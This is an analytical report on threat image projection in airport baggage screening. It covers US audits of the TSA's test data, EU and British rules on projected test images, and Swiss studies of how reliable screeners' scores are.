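The FAA issued new guidance in November 1999, missing its own deadline of 1 October. The guidance set a standard rate for test images, tightened control of passwords and required airlines to keep TIP on in every screening session. Stefani told a Senate subcommittee in April 2000 that the changes should make the data more consistent, but offered no new evidence from airports that they had. Stefani also urged the FAA to put management controls in place before buying TIP machines for checkpoints on a large scale.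 The agency planned to spend $24 million on the first 390 machines that year.

The certification rule never took effect, so it is unknown whether the new controls would have worked once a company's business depended on the scores. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress made most screeners federal employees, and the TSA abandoned the rule as obsolete in 2002. Private companies had little reason left to tamper with the test, but the TSA now employed most screeners and was also responsible for measuring their performance.

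## The US national programme and the 2016 audit of its data

The TSA inherited a TIP system that was switched off. GAO's *Airport Passenger Screening* (2003) reports that officials shut it down immediately after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They feared that screeners would take a projected weapon for a real one, as the system was designed to make them do, and cause delays and panic.

The TSA hired more than 50,000 screeners while TIP was off. In September 2003, covert tests were still its only evidence of whether they could find weapons. Officials told GAO that they had no modems to collect results automatically and too few people to activate the system at airports. They also blamed the delay on a lack of training and on other priorities. Getting results from the machines to headquarters was still a problem in 2016.

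The TSA began reactivating TIP in October 2003. According to a 2005 GAO report, by April 2004 the agency was reactivating it at all but one of more than 1,800 checkpoint lanes and had expanded the library from about 200 images to 2,400. It planned to add at least 50 more each month. The larger library made the test harder to memorise. At the European airport that Buser and colleagues studied, a screener saw about 400 test images a year. At that rate, a screener would see each image about twice a year with a library of 200, and about once every six years with a library of 2,400.

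The TSA did not extend TIP to checked baggage, where the 1999 audit had found operators tampering with the settings. It was working on the technical problems in 2004, but budget cuts that year stopped it from starting the extension. GAO still described TIP as a checkpoint system in 2016.

### From practice to a monthly pass mark

At first, headquarters did not intend to use TIP to judge individual screeners. Officials told GAO that the scores alone did not adequately reflect a screener's performance. But in April 2004 headquarters gave each airport's Federal Security Director, the TSA's senior official there, a way to look up results by screener. In GAO's survey, the directors of over 60% of airports said they used or planned to use TIP scores to evaluate individuals. The directors of half the airports used the scores to find out what training individual screeners needed.

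Headquarters later accepted this view. TSA wrote on a public web page from about 2009, *Threat Image Projection*, that the tests let it evaluate individual performance and shape its training. By 2016, TSA policy required security directors to review the results every month. A screener who found less than a target percentage of the images in a month had to take remedial training.

The target is secret, which is reasonable because publishing it would show an attacker roughly how often the TSA expects screeners to find a weapon. But the secrecy also means the public can't judge whether the target is demanding or whether the TSA has lowered it.

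Many screeners will also miss a monthly target through bad luck. Suppose the target is 80% and a screener sees 34 images a month, the average at the airport Buser and colleagues studied. A screener who finds 85% of images in the long run would miss the target in about 24% of months, and almost certainly at least once a year. One who finds only 75% would still reach it in about 22% of months. Some extra training does a good screener little harm, but a supervisor who treated a single bad month as proof of poor ability would often be wrong.

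Headquarters used the results to maintain the image library. Staff might replace an image that screeners nearly always found with a harder one, since an image that everyone finds does not help to tell good screeners from poor ones. They might also check whether an image that screeners often missed was unrealistically difficult.

But replacing images also changes what a score means. Suppose screeners find 400 of the 2,400 images 98% of the time and the rest 80% of the time, for an average of 83%. If the TSA replaces those 400 with images that screeners find 70% of the time, the average drops to about 78%, even though the screeners are no less skilled. More screeners would then fall short of a fixed target score. To follow performance over several years, the TSA would need to keep some images unchanged and compare results on those alone.

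The TSA also considered an adaptive version of TIP, which would show each screener fewer of the threats they were good at finding and more of the ones they missed. This would probably make practice more useful but the scores harder to compare. A screener who finds 90% of one kind of threat and 60% of another scores 75% on an even mix, but 67.5% if three-quarters of the threats are the harder kind. In December 2004, officials said further work on the adaptive version would depend on funding.

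### What was missing from the database

GAO, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, published an audit of screener training and testing in September 2016. The auditors obtained TIP results from fiscal years 2009 to 2014 and compared average scores across airports in different risk categories. They found the data too incomplete to describe national trends and published no scores.

TSA policy required staff to download the results from each X-ray machine and upload them to a national database every month. GAO found that nearly 14% of airports reported nothing in fiscal year 2013, the worst of the six years. That was roughly 60 of the nearly 440 airports the TSA regulated. The largest airports had improved by 2014, when every airport in the top two risk categories reported at least some results. Among the smallest airports, the share that reported nothing generally rose in 2013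 and 2014.

Some results were missing from the national database because no tests had taken place, and others because they were never sent. Between 2009 and 2012 the TSA was installing new X-ray machines, and it left TIP off on them for an extended period because of software incompatibility. Screeners on those machines got no practice from TIP and no scores. At other airports TIP was running, but the older machines could not send results automatically and staff did not submit them by hand. Those screeners still got their practice, and their security director could review the scores, but headquarters could not.

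The TSA had no process for checking whether every airport had reported. Officials pointed out that some airports had nothing to report for some or all of the year because they were seasonal or had lost their commercial flights. But they could not say how many of the airports with missing data this explained, and acknowledged that it did not explain them all.

The 14% figure also understates the problem, because it counts only airports that sent nothing. An airport with 40 machines that sent results from only one would count as having reported. The TSA could not tell GAO how much data was missing from such airports, because the number and type of machines at each one kept changing. In one official view, the data were probably never complete.

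As with the CTX machines in 1999, the TSA could have used the number of bags screened to estimate roughly how many tests to expect, and it may already have had that number. TSA's *Security Technology Integrated Program (STIP) 101* (2016), a set of slides about a planned equipment network, describes staff copying data from the machines every hour and entering them into a different national database every day. If those data included the number of bags, the TSA could have estimated how many tests were missing without knowing how many machines each airport had.

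The network was supposed to replace manual reporting by sending TIP results to headquarters. Staff there could also have checked each machine's TIP settings, which would have made tampering like that found by auditors in 1999 much easier to spot. The TSA's web page of about 2009 had already described a "vast internal network" that sent new images to every X-ray monitor. But in 2015, after hackers broke into the federal government's personnel office, the TSA put automatic uploading on hold because of security concerns. By May 2016 it had disconnected all its screening equipment from the network.

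The caution was understandable, since the slides describe about 15,000 pieces of equipment running 18 operating systems and list unauthorised changes to settings, both remote and on site, among the risks. If headquarters can check a test's settings over a network, an intruder may be able to change them over it too. But the TSA did not need a network to list each month the airports that had not reported.

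### How much the gaps mattered

The missing results may not have distorted the national average much, especially by 2014, when most of the airports not reporting results were small. Suppose screeners average 80% at the airports that report and 65% at the 14% that do not. If every airport counts equally, the true average is about 78%, two points below the reported one. Small airports screen fewer bags, so the real difference would probably be smaller.

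The gaps were much more serious for oversight. In this example, the average looks fine, but screeners at about 60 airports perform badly and nobody at headquarters knows. Airports that neglect their reports may also neglect the tests or the remedial training. Staff at all ten airports GAO contacted said their directors monitored TIP scores and used them to decide who needed training. Those ten were not a random sample, and GAO concluded that the TSA had no assurance that remedial training was taking place at every airport.

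Security directors also had little incentive to report poor scores. Each was responsible for screening at one or more airports, reviewed the scores there and depended on local staff to send them to headquarters. GAO attributed the gaps to technical problems and weak enforcement and did not accuse anyone of withholding poor scores, but the TSA could not have ruled that out because it did not check who had reported.

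Headquarters made little use of the results it did receive. In 2005 the TSA had planned to use them to measure how well screeners found different kinds of threat and adjust training accordingly. By 2016 it had still not systematically analysed national trends, and officials said that TIP was mainly for local directors. This wasted a lot of information. The TSA screened about 660 million passengers in fiscal year 2014. With one carry-on bag per passenger and one test per 100 bags, that would produce 6.6 million tests a year, about a thousand times the number of covert tests in the TSA's main programme.

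### The TSA's response

The TSA agreed with GAO's recommendations to collect complete data and analyse them nationally. In October 2016 it issued a directive and a handbook with new procedures for running TIP and submitting the results. Headquarters began sending regional offices monthly reports listing the airports with missing data.

As evidence, the TSA gave GAO its report for October 2016 and the follow-up emails from one region, where four airports had sent nothing. By May 2017 the TSA had obtained results from three of them and established that the fourth had too few passengers to produce any. GAO closed the recommendation as implemented. The emails show that the TSA was now checking whether airports had reported, which was an improvement. But they covered only one region and one month, and the check still did not cover whether an airport had sent results from all its machines.

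The national analysis was less useful. In July 2017 the TSA reported that it had examined several months of data. It concluded that TIP was effective at keeping screeners vigilant but could not help to design training, because it inserted threat images into passengers' bags at random. For that, the agency would rely on intelligence, covert tests and separate image-reading sessions. GAO closed this recommendation too, because the TSA had done the analysis.

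The TSA's reasoning is hard to accept. Random insertion makes a single result difficult to interpret, since a screener may miss an object because it landed in a cluttered bag. Over millions of tests, though, the differences between bags largely average out, and the results should show which kinds of threat screeners miss most. Random insertion is therefore an advantage for a national analysis. It is a bigger problem for individual scores, which rest on far fewer tests, yet the TSA had been using those scores to send screeners for remedial training. A better objection would be that TIP doesn't show why screeners miss a threat, but knowing which threats they miss would still help the TSA decide what its training should cover.

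TIP results alone also could not show that the system kept screeners vigilant, because TIP produces no results when it is off. The TSA would have needed to compare screeners with and without TIP on some other test. It had a chance to do this with covert tests during the years when it left TIP off on its new machines, but those machines might also have produced clearer images, and the covert tests of that period had problems too.

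### Why covert tests gave such a different picture

In spring 2015, while GAO was working on its audit, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the TSA's parent department, sent undercover testers through airport checkpoints. The official results are classified, but ABC News reported in June that screeners had missed the test items in 67 of 70 tests, or over 95%. That failure rate may seem hard to explain if screeners were passing their monthly TIP reviews.

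The main reason is that the inspector general tested the screening of passengers themselves, including the body scanners, their software and the officers who dealt with their alarms. TIP tests whether a screener notices an object in an X-ray image of a bag, so the inspector general's results would have been the same even if screeners had found every projected image that spring.

Even a covert test with a bag measures more than TIP does, because it also tests whether a colleague finds the object in the search after a screener spots something suspicious. If screeners spot an object 80% of the time and the search then finds it 75% of the time, the checkpoint stops 60% of such objects. The TIP score would be 80%, because TIP counts the button press as a success.

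Covert testers also choose their methods, whereas TIP draws images at random from a library. In 2003, officials in the TSA's covert testing office told GAO that they deliberately designed tests with a high probability of failure to find weaknesses. If nine of ten ways of attacking a checkpoint fail 95% of the time and the tenth succeeds 95% of the time, a tester who picks among them at random will get through 14% of the time. A tester who knows about the weak point and uses it will get through 95% of the time. Both figures are correct, but the second is closer to what a well-informed attacker would achieve.

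For the same reason, the failure rate on a covert test is hard to interpret without some idea of how hard the test was. Screeners missed 13% of test objects in 1978 and 20% in 1987, and did worse still in the late 1990s, when the FAA made its tests more realistic. Screening may have got worse over those years, but at least part of the change came from the tests.

Seventy attempts are enough to show that performance in these tests was very poor, but too few to compare airports or score individuals. The TSA's covert testing office carried out 3,238 tests between September 2002 and September 2004, fewer than one for every 15 screeners. TIP can produce that many results from a hundred screeners in a month.

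| | TIP | TSA's airport-run covert tests | Inspector general's tests, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test material** | Stored images merged into images of real bags | Physical objects | Physical objects |
| **What counts as success** | The screener reports the image | Screeners follow procedure and stop the object | Equipment and staff together stop the object |
| **Who runs the test** | Software, with local staff responsible for the results | Local TSA staff | Auditors from outside the TSA |
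| **Main weakness** | Missing data and a narrow task | Screeners may recognise the testers | Few tests |

John Roth, the inspector general, told a House subcommittee that the 2015 results had not surprised his office or the TSA, whose own tests had found much the same, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. He presumably meant tests by the TSA's independent red team, because the covert tests that airport staff ran made screening look better.

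Airports ran about 6,500 of these tests a year. In 2015 the TSA hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports, and screeners at most of those airports did worse than they had with local testers. TSA officials thought local staff were having trouble keeping the tests secret. Staff at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said it was hard to find testers the screeners would not recognise. The gap narrowed over the next six months. But in 2019, after comparing thousands of results from the airport-run tests with those of headquarters teams, GAO reported that the TSA still could not ensure the quality of the airport-run tests.

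The TSA had become suspicious of the airport-run tests partly because some airports' detection rates were so high. Yet in its response to the 2016 audit, it said it had begun working with the airports that had the highest TIP scores to look for good practices that others could copy. Some of those airports may well have had excellent training, but after the experience with covert tests, and with the CTX machines in 1999, the TSA should first have checked that the airports' settings were correct and their data complete.

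### Checkpoint scanners since 2017

The TSA is changing its equipment again, replacing older X-ray machines, which produce flat images of carry-on bags, with computed tomography (CT) scanners, which produce three-dimensional ones. The travel magazine Afar reported that the agency had installed 1,162 CT scanners at 296 airports by 6 July 2026. The original plan was to replace more than 2,000 machines, so the change is roughly half complete.

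A search of public sources found no statement from 2025 or 2026 on how the TSA uses TIP, or on whether it runs on the CT scanners. DHS OIG's *DHS Did Not Effectively Oversee TSA's Acquisition of Computed Tomography Systems* (2021) lists the scanners' main performance requirements, which cover matters such as detection, safety and speed, but not TIP. The TSA may well include TIP among its lesser requirements, but it is worth checking whether the scanners run it, because the TSA's last big change of machines left many screeners without TIP for years.

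Outside scrutiny of the purchase has also been less certain. GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that DHS dissolved the office that oversaw its major acquisitions, including the checkpoint scanners, in October 2025 and had re-established at least part of it by May 2026.

To run TIP on CT scanners, the TSA would need three-dimensional images of its threat objects, because the flat pictures in its old library cannot simply be merged into a three-dimensional image that the screener can rotate. Collecting scores could also take longer, because the first 300 CT scanners handled about 170 items an hour, against about 354 for the older machines. A screener tested once per 100 bags would therefore see about half as many tests an hour.

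Automatic reporting may also have been delayed. The TSA left connecting these scanners to a network until the second stage of the programme, according to a report in HSToday, a homeland security news outlet. The report came after the first stage had delivered 473 of its planned 771 scanners by September 2022. Until a scanner is connected, staff presumably still have to collect any TIP results by hand.

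The scanners also highlight suspicious areas of a bag automatically, which could affect what TIP would measure. If the software highlights the projected object, a screener may find it just by checking the highlighted area. If it highlights real threats but never projected ones, the test will be harder than the real task, and screeners may learn that a threat without a highlight is probably a test. The TSA would need the software to highlight projected threats about as often as real ones, and to record which ones it highlighted.

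## European and British rules on threat image projection

European law divides responsibility for airport screening among more bodies than the American system does. The European Commission writes common rules, and each member state names an "appropriate authority" to enforce them. A national security programme then assigns each task to the authority, the airport, an airline or another body. The rules on TIP are in the annex to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), which has applied since February 2016.

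Chapter 11 of the annex covers staff and chapter 12 covers equipment. Chapter 12's section on TIP sets conditions for a TIP system but does not require any airport to have one. Buser and colleagues describe TIP as one of several measures a national programme can include, alongside, for example, searching a fixed share of bags by hand.

### Protecting the settings

Several of the equipment rules address the kind of tampering that American auditors found in 1999. Only authorised people may access the controls. Each system must have an administrator responsible for its configuration. The national authority must regularly check that the configuration is correct, the projected images are realistic and relevant, and the library is up to date.

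This is a clear improvement on the FAA's instruction to "turn TIP on", but the public text does not specify who should employ the administrator. An airport could appoint one of its own managers, who may want the scores to look good. The text also does not explicitly require a log of changes, although the administrator's job is "configuration management", which normally includes keeping one.

Another rule covers software that automatically clears simple bags without a screener looking at them. The software must not clear a CTI, because the screener would then never see the test.

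### When TIP counts as training

The only public figure for the size of a TIP library comes from the rules on training. People who operate X-ray machines need regular practice in recognising threats, and the European Commission allows two ways of providing it. One is at least six hours of classroom or computer-based training every six months. The other is TIP itself, which counts as training if the library holds at least 6,000 images of at least 1,500 different threat objects and the screener spends at least a third of their working hours on a machine that uses TIP.

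Buser and colleagues studied an airport whose two libraries were much smaller, with about 250 objects each. The airport told them that both complied with European rules. The libraries were evidently large enough to test screeners but not to replace the six hours of training.

A larger library is also harder to memorise, and the training rule gives airports a financial reason to choose one. With a smaller library, an airport with 500 screeners would have to release them for a total of 6,000 hours of training a year.

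Screeners would probably get less practice through TIP, though. At the airport in the study, each screener saw an average of 345 test images every six months. Six hours of computer training would provide 540 threats if an image appeared every 20 seconds and half of the images contained a threat. TIP provides fewer, but under real working conditions and spread over the whole six months. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) moved computer training slightly closer to this with a request that airports spread it evenly over each six months where they can.

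Airports can also combine the two methods by building computer training from the TIP images that screeners miss most often and images of recently captured threats. A screener may see each of these images in training only once in three years. In 2017 the TSA told GAO that TIP results could not help it design training, but European law had already allowed airports to use them for that purpose for more than a year.

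### What the public rules leave out

| | What the public text requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Library size** | 6,000 images if TIP is to count as training; enough CTIs to make a repeat within 12 months unlikely | The minimum number of FTIs for testing alone |
| **Renewal** | An up-to-date library | How many images to replace, and how often |
| **Projection rate** | A rate that the administrator can set | The rate itself |
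| **Log-in** | A unique identifier for each screener | How to check that the right person is using it |
| **Records** | Storage of individual results for at least 12 months | Whether the authority receives them |
| **Low scores** | Nothing specific to TIP | The pass mark and what follows a low score |

The Commission put the sensitive details in an unpublished decision addressed to the member states, Implementing Decision C(2015) 8005. The public regulation refers to this decision for further requirements on TIP, so the decision probably contains some of the missing figures, and national programmes may contain others. Buser and colleagues report that the EU prescribes extra training for screeners whose TIP scores fall below a threshold. The public rules on TIP contain no such requirement, so it presumably comes from the unpublished decision. The latest amendment, *Commission Implementing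 Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026), left the TIP rules unchanged and made none of this public.

Keeping the pass mark secret makes sense because it gives some indication of how often screeners miss weapons. The case for secrecy is weaker for the projection rate, which researchers have published anyway, and weaker still for the rate at which images are renewed. The airport in the study replaced at least 10% of its images each year. If it replaced exactly 10%, chosen at random, about two-thirds of the original library would still be in use after four years. A rising score could then mean that screeners had become better at finding threats or that they had learned to recognise the images. Knowing the required renewal rate would help an attacker very little, but it would help outsiders judge how much to trust the scores.

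### The British system

The United Kingdom kept the European regulation when it left the EU, but has since been moving the contents into a document the public cannot read. *The Aviation Security (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) deleted all of chapter 12, including the rules on TIP. Chapter 11, on recruitment and training, is the last substantive chapter left, and will be removed on 25 January 2027, according to the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Aviation Security (Amendment, Revocation and Consequential Provision) Regulations* (2026). The 2026 regulations were signed in March that year and completed their passage through both Houses in May (UK Parliament, 2026).

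The replacement is the Single Consolidated Direction, a set of orders from the Transport Secretary to airports, airlines and other companies. The Department for Transport says the requirements will stay largely the same. It also says having them in one place will make them easier to follow and quicker to change when a threat emerges. The department does not publish the direction because hostile readers could use it to get around security measures.

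Parliament receives an annual count of the directions and enforcement notices that officials have issued. Kane (2025), then the aviation minister, reported that the system covered 45 British airports at the end of 2024 and that officials had served no enforcement notices that year or the year before. This could be because every airport complied or because inspectors settled problems informally, and the count cannot show which. By contrast, the public knows about the tampering of 1999 and the TSA's missing data because American auditors published what they found.

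The fullest public account of TIP in Britain comes from a contractor. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, a promotional page from a British defence company, says that the national programme regulates the use of TIP for cabin baggage and that the company has supported this work for more than 20 years. The work passes through several hands:

1. QinetiQ creates and manages the threat items.
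2. Another company uses those items to produce a TIP library. QinetiQ does not say what kind of company, but X-ray manufacturers are the likeliest.
3. QinetiQ reviews the images for quality and consistency on behalf of the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the aviation regulator, and the Department for Transport.
4. Airports use the library on their machines, and the software records how each screener responds.
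5. QinetiQ processes the results from British airports and prepares a monthly summary for the CAA and the department.

The Transport Secretary sets the rules. Department officials and CAA auditors can serve an enforcement notice on an airport that breaks them.

This arrangement avoids two of the American problems. Libraries for different machines start from the same threat items, which makes scores from different airports easier to compare. Someone outside the airports also handles the results every month, so QinetiQ should quickly notice when an airport's results are missing, if it checks them against a list of airports.

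One company, QinetiQ, supplies the threat items, reviews the images made from them and analyses the scores. This is a weakness because, if screeners missed an image because it was badly made, QinetiQ would have to find fault with its own review. There is no evidence that this has caused problems, but a second reviewer would be a sensible precaution, especially as outsiders cannot read the requirements that QinetiQ checks the images against.

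### International standards

Both systems operate under the Convention on International Civil Aviation. Annex 17 to the convention contains security standards published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. The Department for Transport's draft regulations (2026) restate British duties to match that annex. The Transport Secretary must maintain a national security programme, a training policy for the people who carry it out, and a quality control programme to regularly check compliance and the effectiveness of the security measures.

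TIP is one way to meet the last of these duties, but the department's statement of them does not mention it. ICAO gives more detailed advice in its Aviation Security Manual, which is restricted. The published international rules require countries to check that their security works but let them choose the method.

### What happens to the screener

Under European law, X-ray operators must renew their certification at least every three years. Since January 2026 this has involved three parts, as the European Commission set out in its 2025 amendment:

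- a theory test or an interview with a panel;
- a standardised image-interpretation test, with images of varying difficulty that cover every relevant category of prohibited item;
- either a practical test or an evaluation of the screener's performance at work, as the national authority decides.

Screeners who do not pass within a reasonable time, normally three months at most, lose their authorisation to do the job.

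TIP scores fit most naturally into the evaluation of performance at work, although that evaluation must cover all of a screener's duties and TIP measures only one of them. The evaluation was compulsory before 2026, but an authority can now choose the practical test instead, so the amendment may reduce TIP's influence on certification.

It also introduced an exception for the evaluation of performance at work, which an employer may conduct. The authority, or someone acting for it, must carry out every other part of the certification, and a training institute that certifies screeners for the authority must be fully independent of the companies that employ them. TIP scores are most useful in the part that employers may conduct, even though employers may be short of staff and have good reason to want their screeners to pass.

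The storage rule creates a smaller problem. A TIP system has to be able to store results for only 12 months, while certification can last three years. An airport that deleted results after 12 months would have no record of most of a three-year certification period. Records of recurrent training must be kept for as long as the screener's contract lasts, so airports that count TIP as training should have to keep results for longer.

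Between certifications, a low TIP score can lead to extra training and a further image-interpretation test. Some airports also give rewards or penalties based on the scores, but Buser and colleagues do not say how large these are.

### Should scores have consequences?

One reason to attach consequences to test results is that an airport would be irresponsible to do nothing when it knows a screener regularly misses bombs in test images. People may also pay more attention to a test that counts.

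One objection is that the scores are too imprecise. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, for any score that has consequences for an individual, including compulsory training. At the airport they studied, reaching 0.8 required an average of 214 test images per screener. A part-time screener may not see that many in six months.

The required precision should depend on how much harm a mistake does. An unnecessary training course takes a few hours of a good screener's time, but a good screener who loses pay or a job suffers a real injustice. The image-interpretation test gives a screener with an unlucky TIP score a second chance. Suppose that in any half-year a good screener has a 10% chance of falling below the TIP threshold and a 5% chance of failing the test that follows. If the two are independent, only 0.5% of good screeners would fail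 both. For weak screeners with chances of 60% and 70%, the figure would be 42%. Most weak screeners would get through any one half-year, but over three years 96% would fail both in at least one half-year if their skills did not improve, compared with 3% of good screeners.

A bonus usually has no such second stage. If 100 screeners would each find 90% of test images in the long run, about 10 of them would score 92% or more over 345 images by luck. An airport that paid a bonus for scoring 92% would pay those 10 even though they were no better than the other 90.

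The other objection is that people will change their behaviour to score well on the test. A screener who finds 80% of threats and stops 5% of harmless bags can reach a hit rate of 90% just by pressing the button more readily. On the standard model with equally wide curves, the false alarm rate would rise to about 11%. With the correction that Sterchi and colleagues recommend, it would rise to about 22%. The screener would also catch more real threats, but the airport would search about two to four times as many harmless bags because of its bonus scheme, without having decided to do so.

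Looking at false alarms as well as hits would discourage this, but the TIP system in the study gave only the total number of other bags that screeners rejected. Many of those bags broke a rule, for instance because a passenger had left a laptop or too much liquid inside, so penalising screeners for every rejection would punish them for correct decisions.

Screeners can also learn the images or the signs that an image is artificial, and employers can choose easier images or replace them less often. Larger rewards make this more tempting. Extra training followed by a separate test seems a reasonable response to a low TIP score, because it is little burden on a good screener and helps a weak one somewhat. Bonuses and fines are much harder to justify unless the airport has enough results for each person, takes false alarms into account and lets someone with no stake in the scores choose the images.

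## Two Swiss studies of 2005: one set of scores consistent, the other not

Whether it is fair to retrain a screener for a low score or pay a bonus for a high one depends partly on whether the same person would score about the same on different test images. Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger, psychologists at the University of Zurich, checked this with TIP scores and found them consistent for hold baggage but not for cabin baggage.

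### What reliability means

Psychologists call this kind of consistency reliability. The standard model treats each score as the sum of a true score, which is what the person would average over an unlimited number of tests, and an error due to chance. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that comes from their true scores:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

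Reliability runs from 0, where the scores are entirely due to luck, to 1, where luck plays no part. Buser and colleagues give 0.7 as the usual minimum for a first indication of who is doing well, and recommend 0.8 for scores that have consequences.

Nobody can observe a true score, so researchers estimate reliability. In the split-half method, they divide each person's results into two halves, score the halves separately and calculate the correlation between the two scores across the whole group. The correlation shows how well a person's score on one half predicts their score on the other, with 1 meaning perfectly and 0 meaning not at all.

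Hofer and Schwaninger compared each screener's hit rate on odd days with the rate on even days, and the rate over one or more months with the rate over the months that followed. Neither comparison is a standard split-half test, because TIP picks images at random, so every screener took a different test.

### The two sets of scores

The cabin-baggage study followed 333 screeners for seven months. They worked with the kind of standard library that came with TIP machines at the time, which was based on an FAA specification.

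The hold-baggage study followed 74 screeners for 16 months with a purpose-built library of CTIs. Police experts chose 64 bombs from a large image database to represent the different types. The researchers combined each bomb with eight bags, which eight screening experts had rated for difficulty, and also included every bag without its bomb. (Hofer and Schwaninger give the total as 1,028 images, but 64 × 8 × 2 is 1,024.)

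| | Cabin baggage | Hold baggage |
|---|---|---|
| **Screeners** | 333 | 74 |
| **Test rate** | 1 per 50 bags | 1 per 30 bags, half of them harmless |
| **Odd and even days, one month** | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| **Odd and even days, whole study** | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| **Successive periods** | 0.32 to 0.58 (one to three months each) | 0.60 (one month each), 0.75 (eight months each) |

Suppose an airport picks out the tenth of its screeners who scored lowest on odd days. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.33 means that about 23% of those screeners would also be in the lowest tenth on even days, compared with 10% by chance. With a correlation of 0.94, about 76% would be.

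In hold baggage, scores from successive periods agreed less closely than scores from odd and even days. This would be expected if some screeners improved or got worse over the 16 months, because splitting the scores by alternate days spreads any such change over both halves. The lower figure is more useful to an airport that wants to know who will need help next year. At 0.75, about half of the screeners in the lowest tenth in one period would still be in the lowest tenth in the next.

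In cabin baggage the order was reversed, and Hofer and Schwaninger do not explain why. They averaged separate odd–even correlations for guns, knives and bombs, so each correlation used only part of a screener's results. If the monthly comparisons used all the results together, that could explain the gap.

The reliability of the cabin scores was also somewhat higher than these figures. Buser and colleagues point out that a split-half correlation gives the reliability of only half the data, and that Hofer and Schwaninger did not correct for this. The usual Spearman–Brown correction raises the best cabin figure from 0.58 to about 0.73 for a full six months, which would be enough for a rough first look but not for decisions about individuals. It raises the figure for one month of hold-baggage scores from 0.70 to about 0.82.

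### An easy library

Hofer and Schwaninger's first explanation for the difference is that the cabin library was too easy. Hit rates were very high and hardly varied between screeners, a ceiling effect. In hold baggage, hit rates were lower and varied much more.

A ceiling effect lowers reliability even if the test measures each person accurately. *Reliability and statistical power* (Krajcsi, 2026) distinguishes the amount of error in a measurement from its size relative to the differences between people. The usual reliability figure reflects only the relative size, so a test can be less reliable among university students than among everyone of the same age, simply because the students are more alike.

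With 100 test images per screener, the arithmetic might look like this:

| | Demanding library | Easy library |
|---|---|---|
| **Average true hit rate** | 80% | 95% |
| **Spread of true hit rates (standard deviation)** | 8 points | 1 point |
| **Spread due to chance** | 4 points | 2.2 points |
| **Reliability** | 0.80 | 0.17 |

Each score from the easy library is closer to the screener's true hit rate, but the scores are almost useless for ranking people. An airport that used them to pick its lowest scorers for training would mostly be choosing by luck. The scores could still be useful for confirming that nobody falls far below the rest on easy images.

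The images may have been easy for a practical reason. In *Increasing Efficiency in Airport Security Screening*, Schwaninger (2004) argued that airports introducing TIP had to start with a fairly easy library, because difficult images appearing at random could disrupt operations. The cabin screeners had also worked with the same library for several weeks, under shared log-ins, before the study began to record individual scores, so some had probably learned to recognise images. The hold-baggage screeners had a practice period too, but with different images from those in the study.

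Hofer and Schwaninger recommend scoring individuals with a large library that has a representative sample of threats of varying difficulty. They also suggest that airports consider removing the easiest and hardest images, which conflicts with the first recommendation. An image that nearly everyone misses does little to separate good screeners from poor ones, but it may show a threat that staff can't find, which the airport needs to know. Removing it would also make the average hit rate look better. It would be safer to leave such images out of individual scores but keep them for training and for judging the checkpoint as a whole.

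### Random objects in random bags

The second explanation is that the difficulty of an FTI varies with the passenger's bag and the object's position in it, while a CTI is the same for everyone. Schwaninger, Bolfing and colleagues later analysed about 16,000 TIP results from a large European airport and ran a controlled test with 200 screeners (*The Impact of Image Based Factors and Training on Threat Detection Performance*, 2008). They found that the object's angle, its overlap with other things in the bag and the bag's complexity all helped to explain why some images were harder than others.

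This explanation is weaker than it first appears, though, because the hold system also chose its images at random, so its screeners, like the cabin screeners, got different mixtures of easy and hard bags. In a single test drawn at random, luck matters just as much whether the difficulty comes from the choice of image or from the bag around the object.

Giving every screener the same images would reduce the chance variation in scores only moderately. Suppose screeners find half the images in a library 98% of the time and the other half 62% of the time. If each screener saw 50 randomly chosen images, the scores of equally good screeners would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points. If everyone saw the same 50, with 25 of each kind, the standard deviation would be about 5.1 points. An airport could get the same improvement by showing each screener about 25% more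 randomly chosen images.

The ceiling effect therefore seems the likelier main cause, but the two studies are not enough to establish this, because they differed in the library, the threats, the practice period and the kind of image. Hofer and Schwaninger also did not report how many test images each screener saw, and more images alone would make scores more reliable. They left open whether cabin TIP could ever produce reliable scores, and were already running a study with a larger and harder library.

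Schwaninger had proposed a "testing mode" for a new TIP system at Zurich airport. It would set aside perhaps 30% to 50% of test images for measurement and show every screener the same FTIs equally often over a given period. The objects would still appear in different bags, so a fair comparison would also have to allow for the difficulty of each finished image. Bolfing, Michel and Schwaninger tried to estimate that difficulty by computer in *Assessing Image Difficulty in X-Ray Screening Using Image Processing Algorithms* (2006). Their estimates correlated at 0.74 with the hit rates of 12 students, about as well as estimates based on the students' own ratings of the images. The result is promising, but the students had no screening experience, and the researchers tested the model on the same 64 images they had used to fit it.

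### Consistent at what?

A hit rate can be reliable without measuring skill. In the formula for reliability, any lasting difference between people counts as a true difference, including a difference in how readily they raise the alarm. If some screeners always stop bags on slight suspicion and others always wait for strong evidence, their hit rates will differ consistently even when they are equally good at recognising bombs.

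Hofer and Schwaninger found large differences of this kind. In cabin baggage, individual screeners' non-TIP alarm rates over the seven months ranged from 0% to 19% of passengers' bags. The numbers of bags were estimated, but errors in those estimates probably explain at most a small part of this range.

Sterchi and colleagues later showed how much a screener's hit rate can depend on readiness to raise the alarm. In one part of their simulated task, they told screeners to clear a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Among the 21 who changed their behaviour, the hit rate for familiar threats rose from 79% to 90%, and the false alarm rate from 9% to 25%. The typical time to clear a harmless bag rose from about 6 seconds to more than 9.

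So the results of a screener who finds 90% of test images and stops 19% of other bags need closer examination. If all those other alarms were false, and the screener became more reluctant to stop bags and stopped only 4% of harmless ones, the hit rate would fall to about 66% under the standard model, or about 80% with the correction that Sterchi and colleagues recommend.

A rate near 0% is also hard to interpret. A screener with a high hit rate and hardly any other alarms may be excellent, may have learned to tell projected images from real ones, or may send doubtful bags for a search without pressing the TIP button. A supervisor would have to watch the screener at work to find out.

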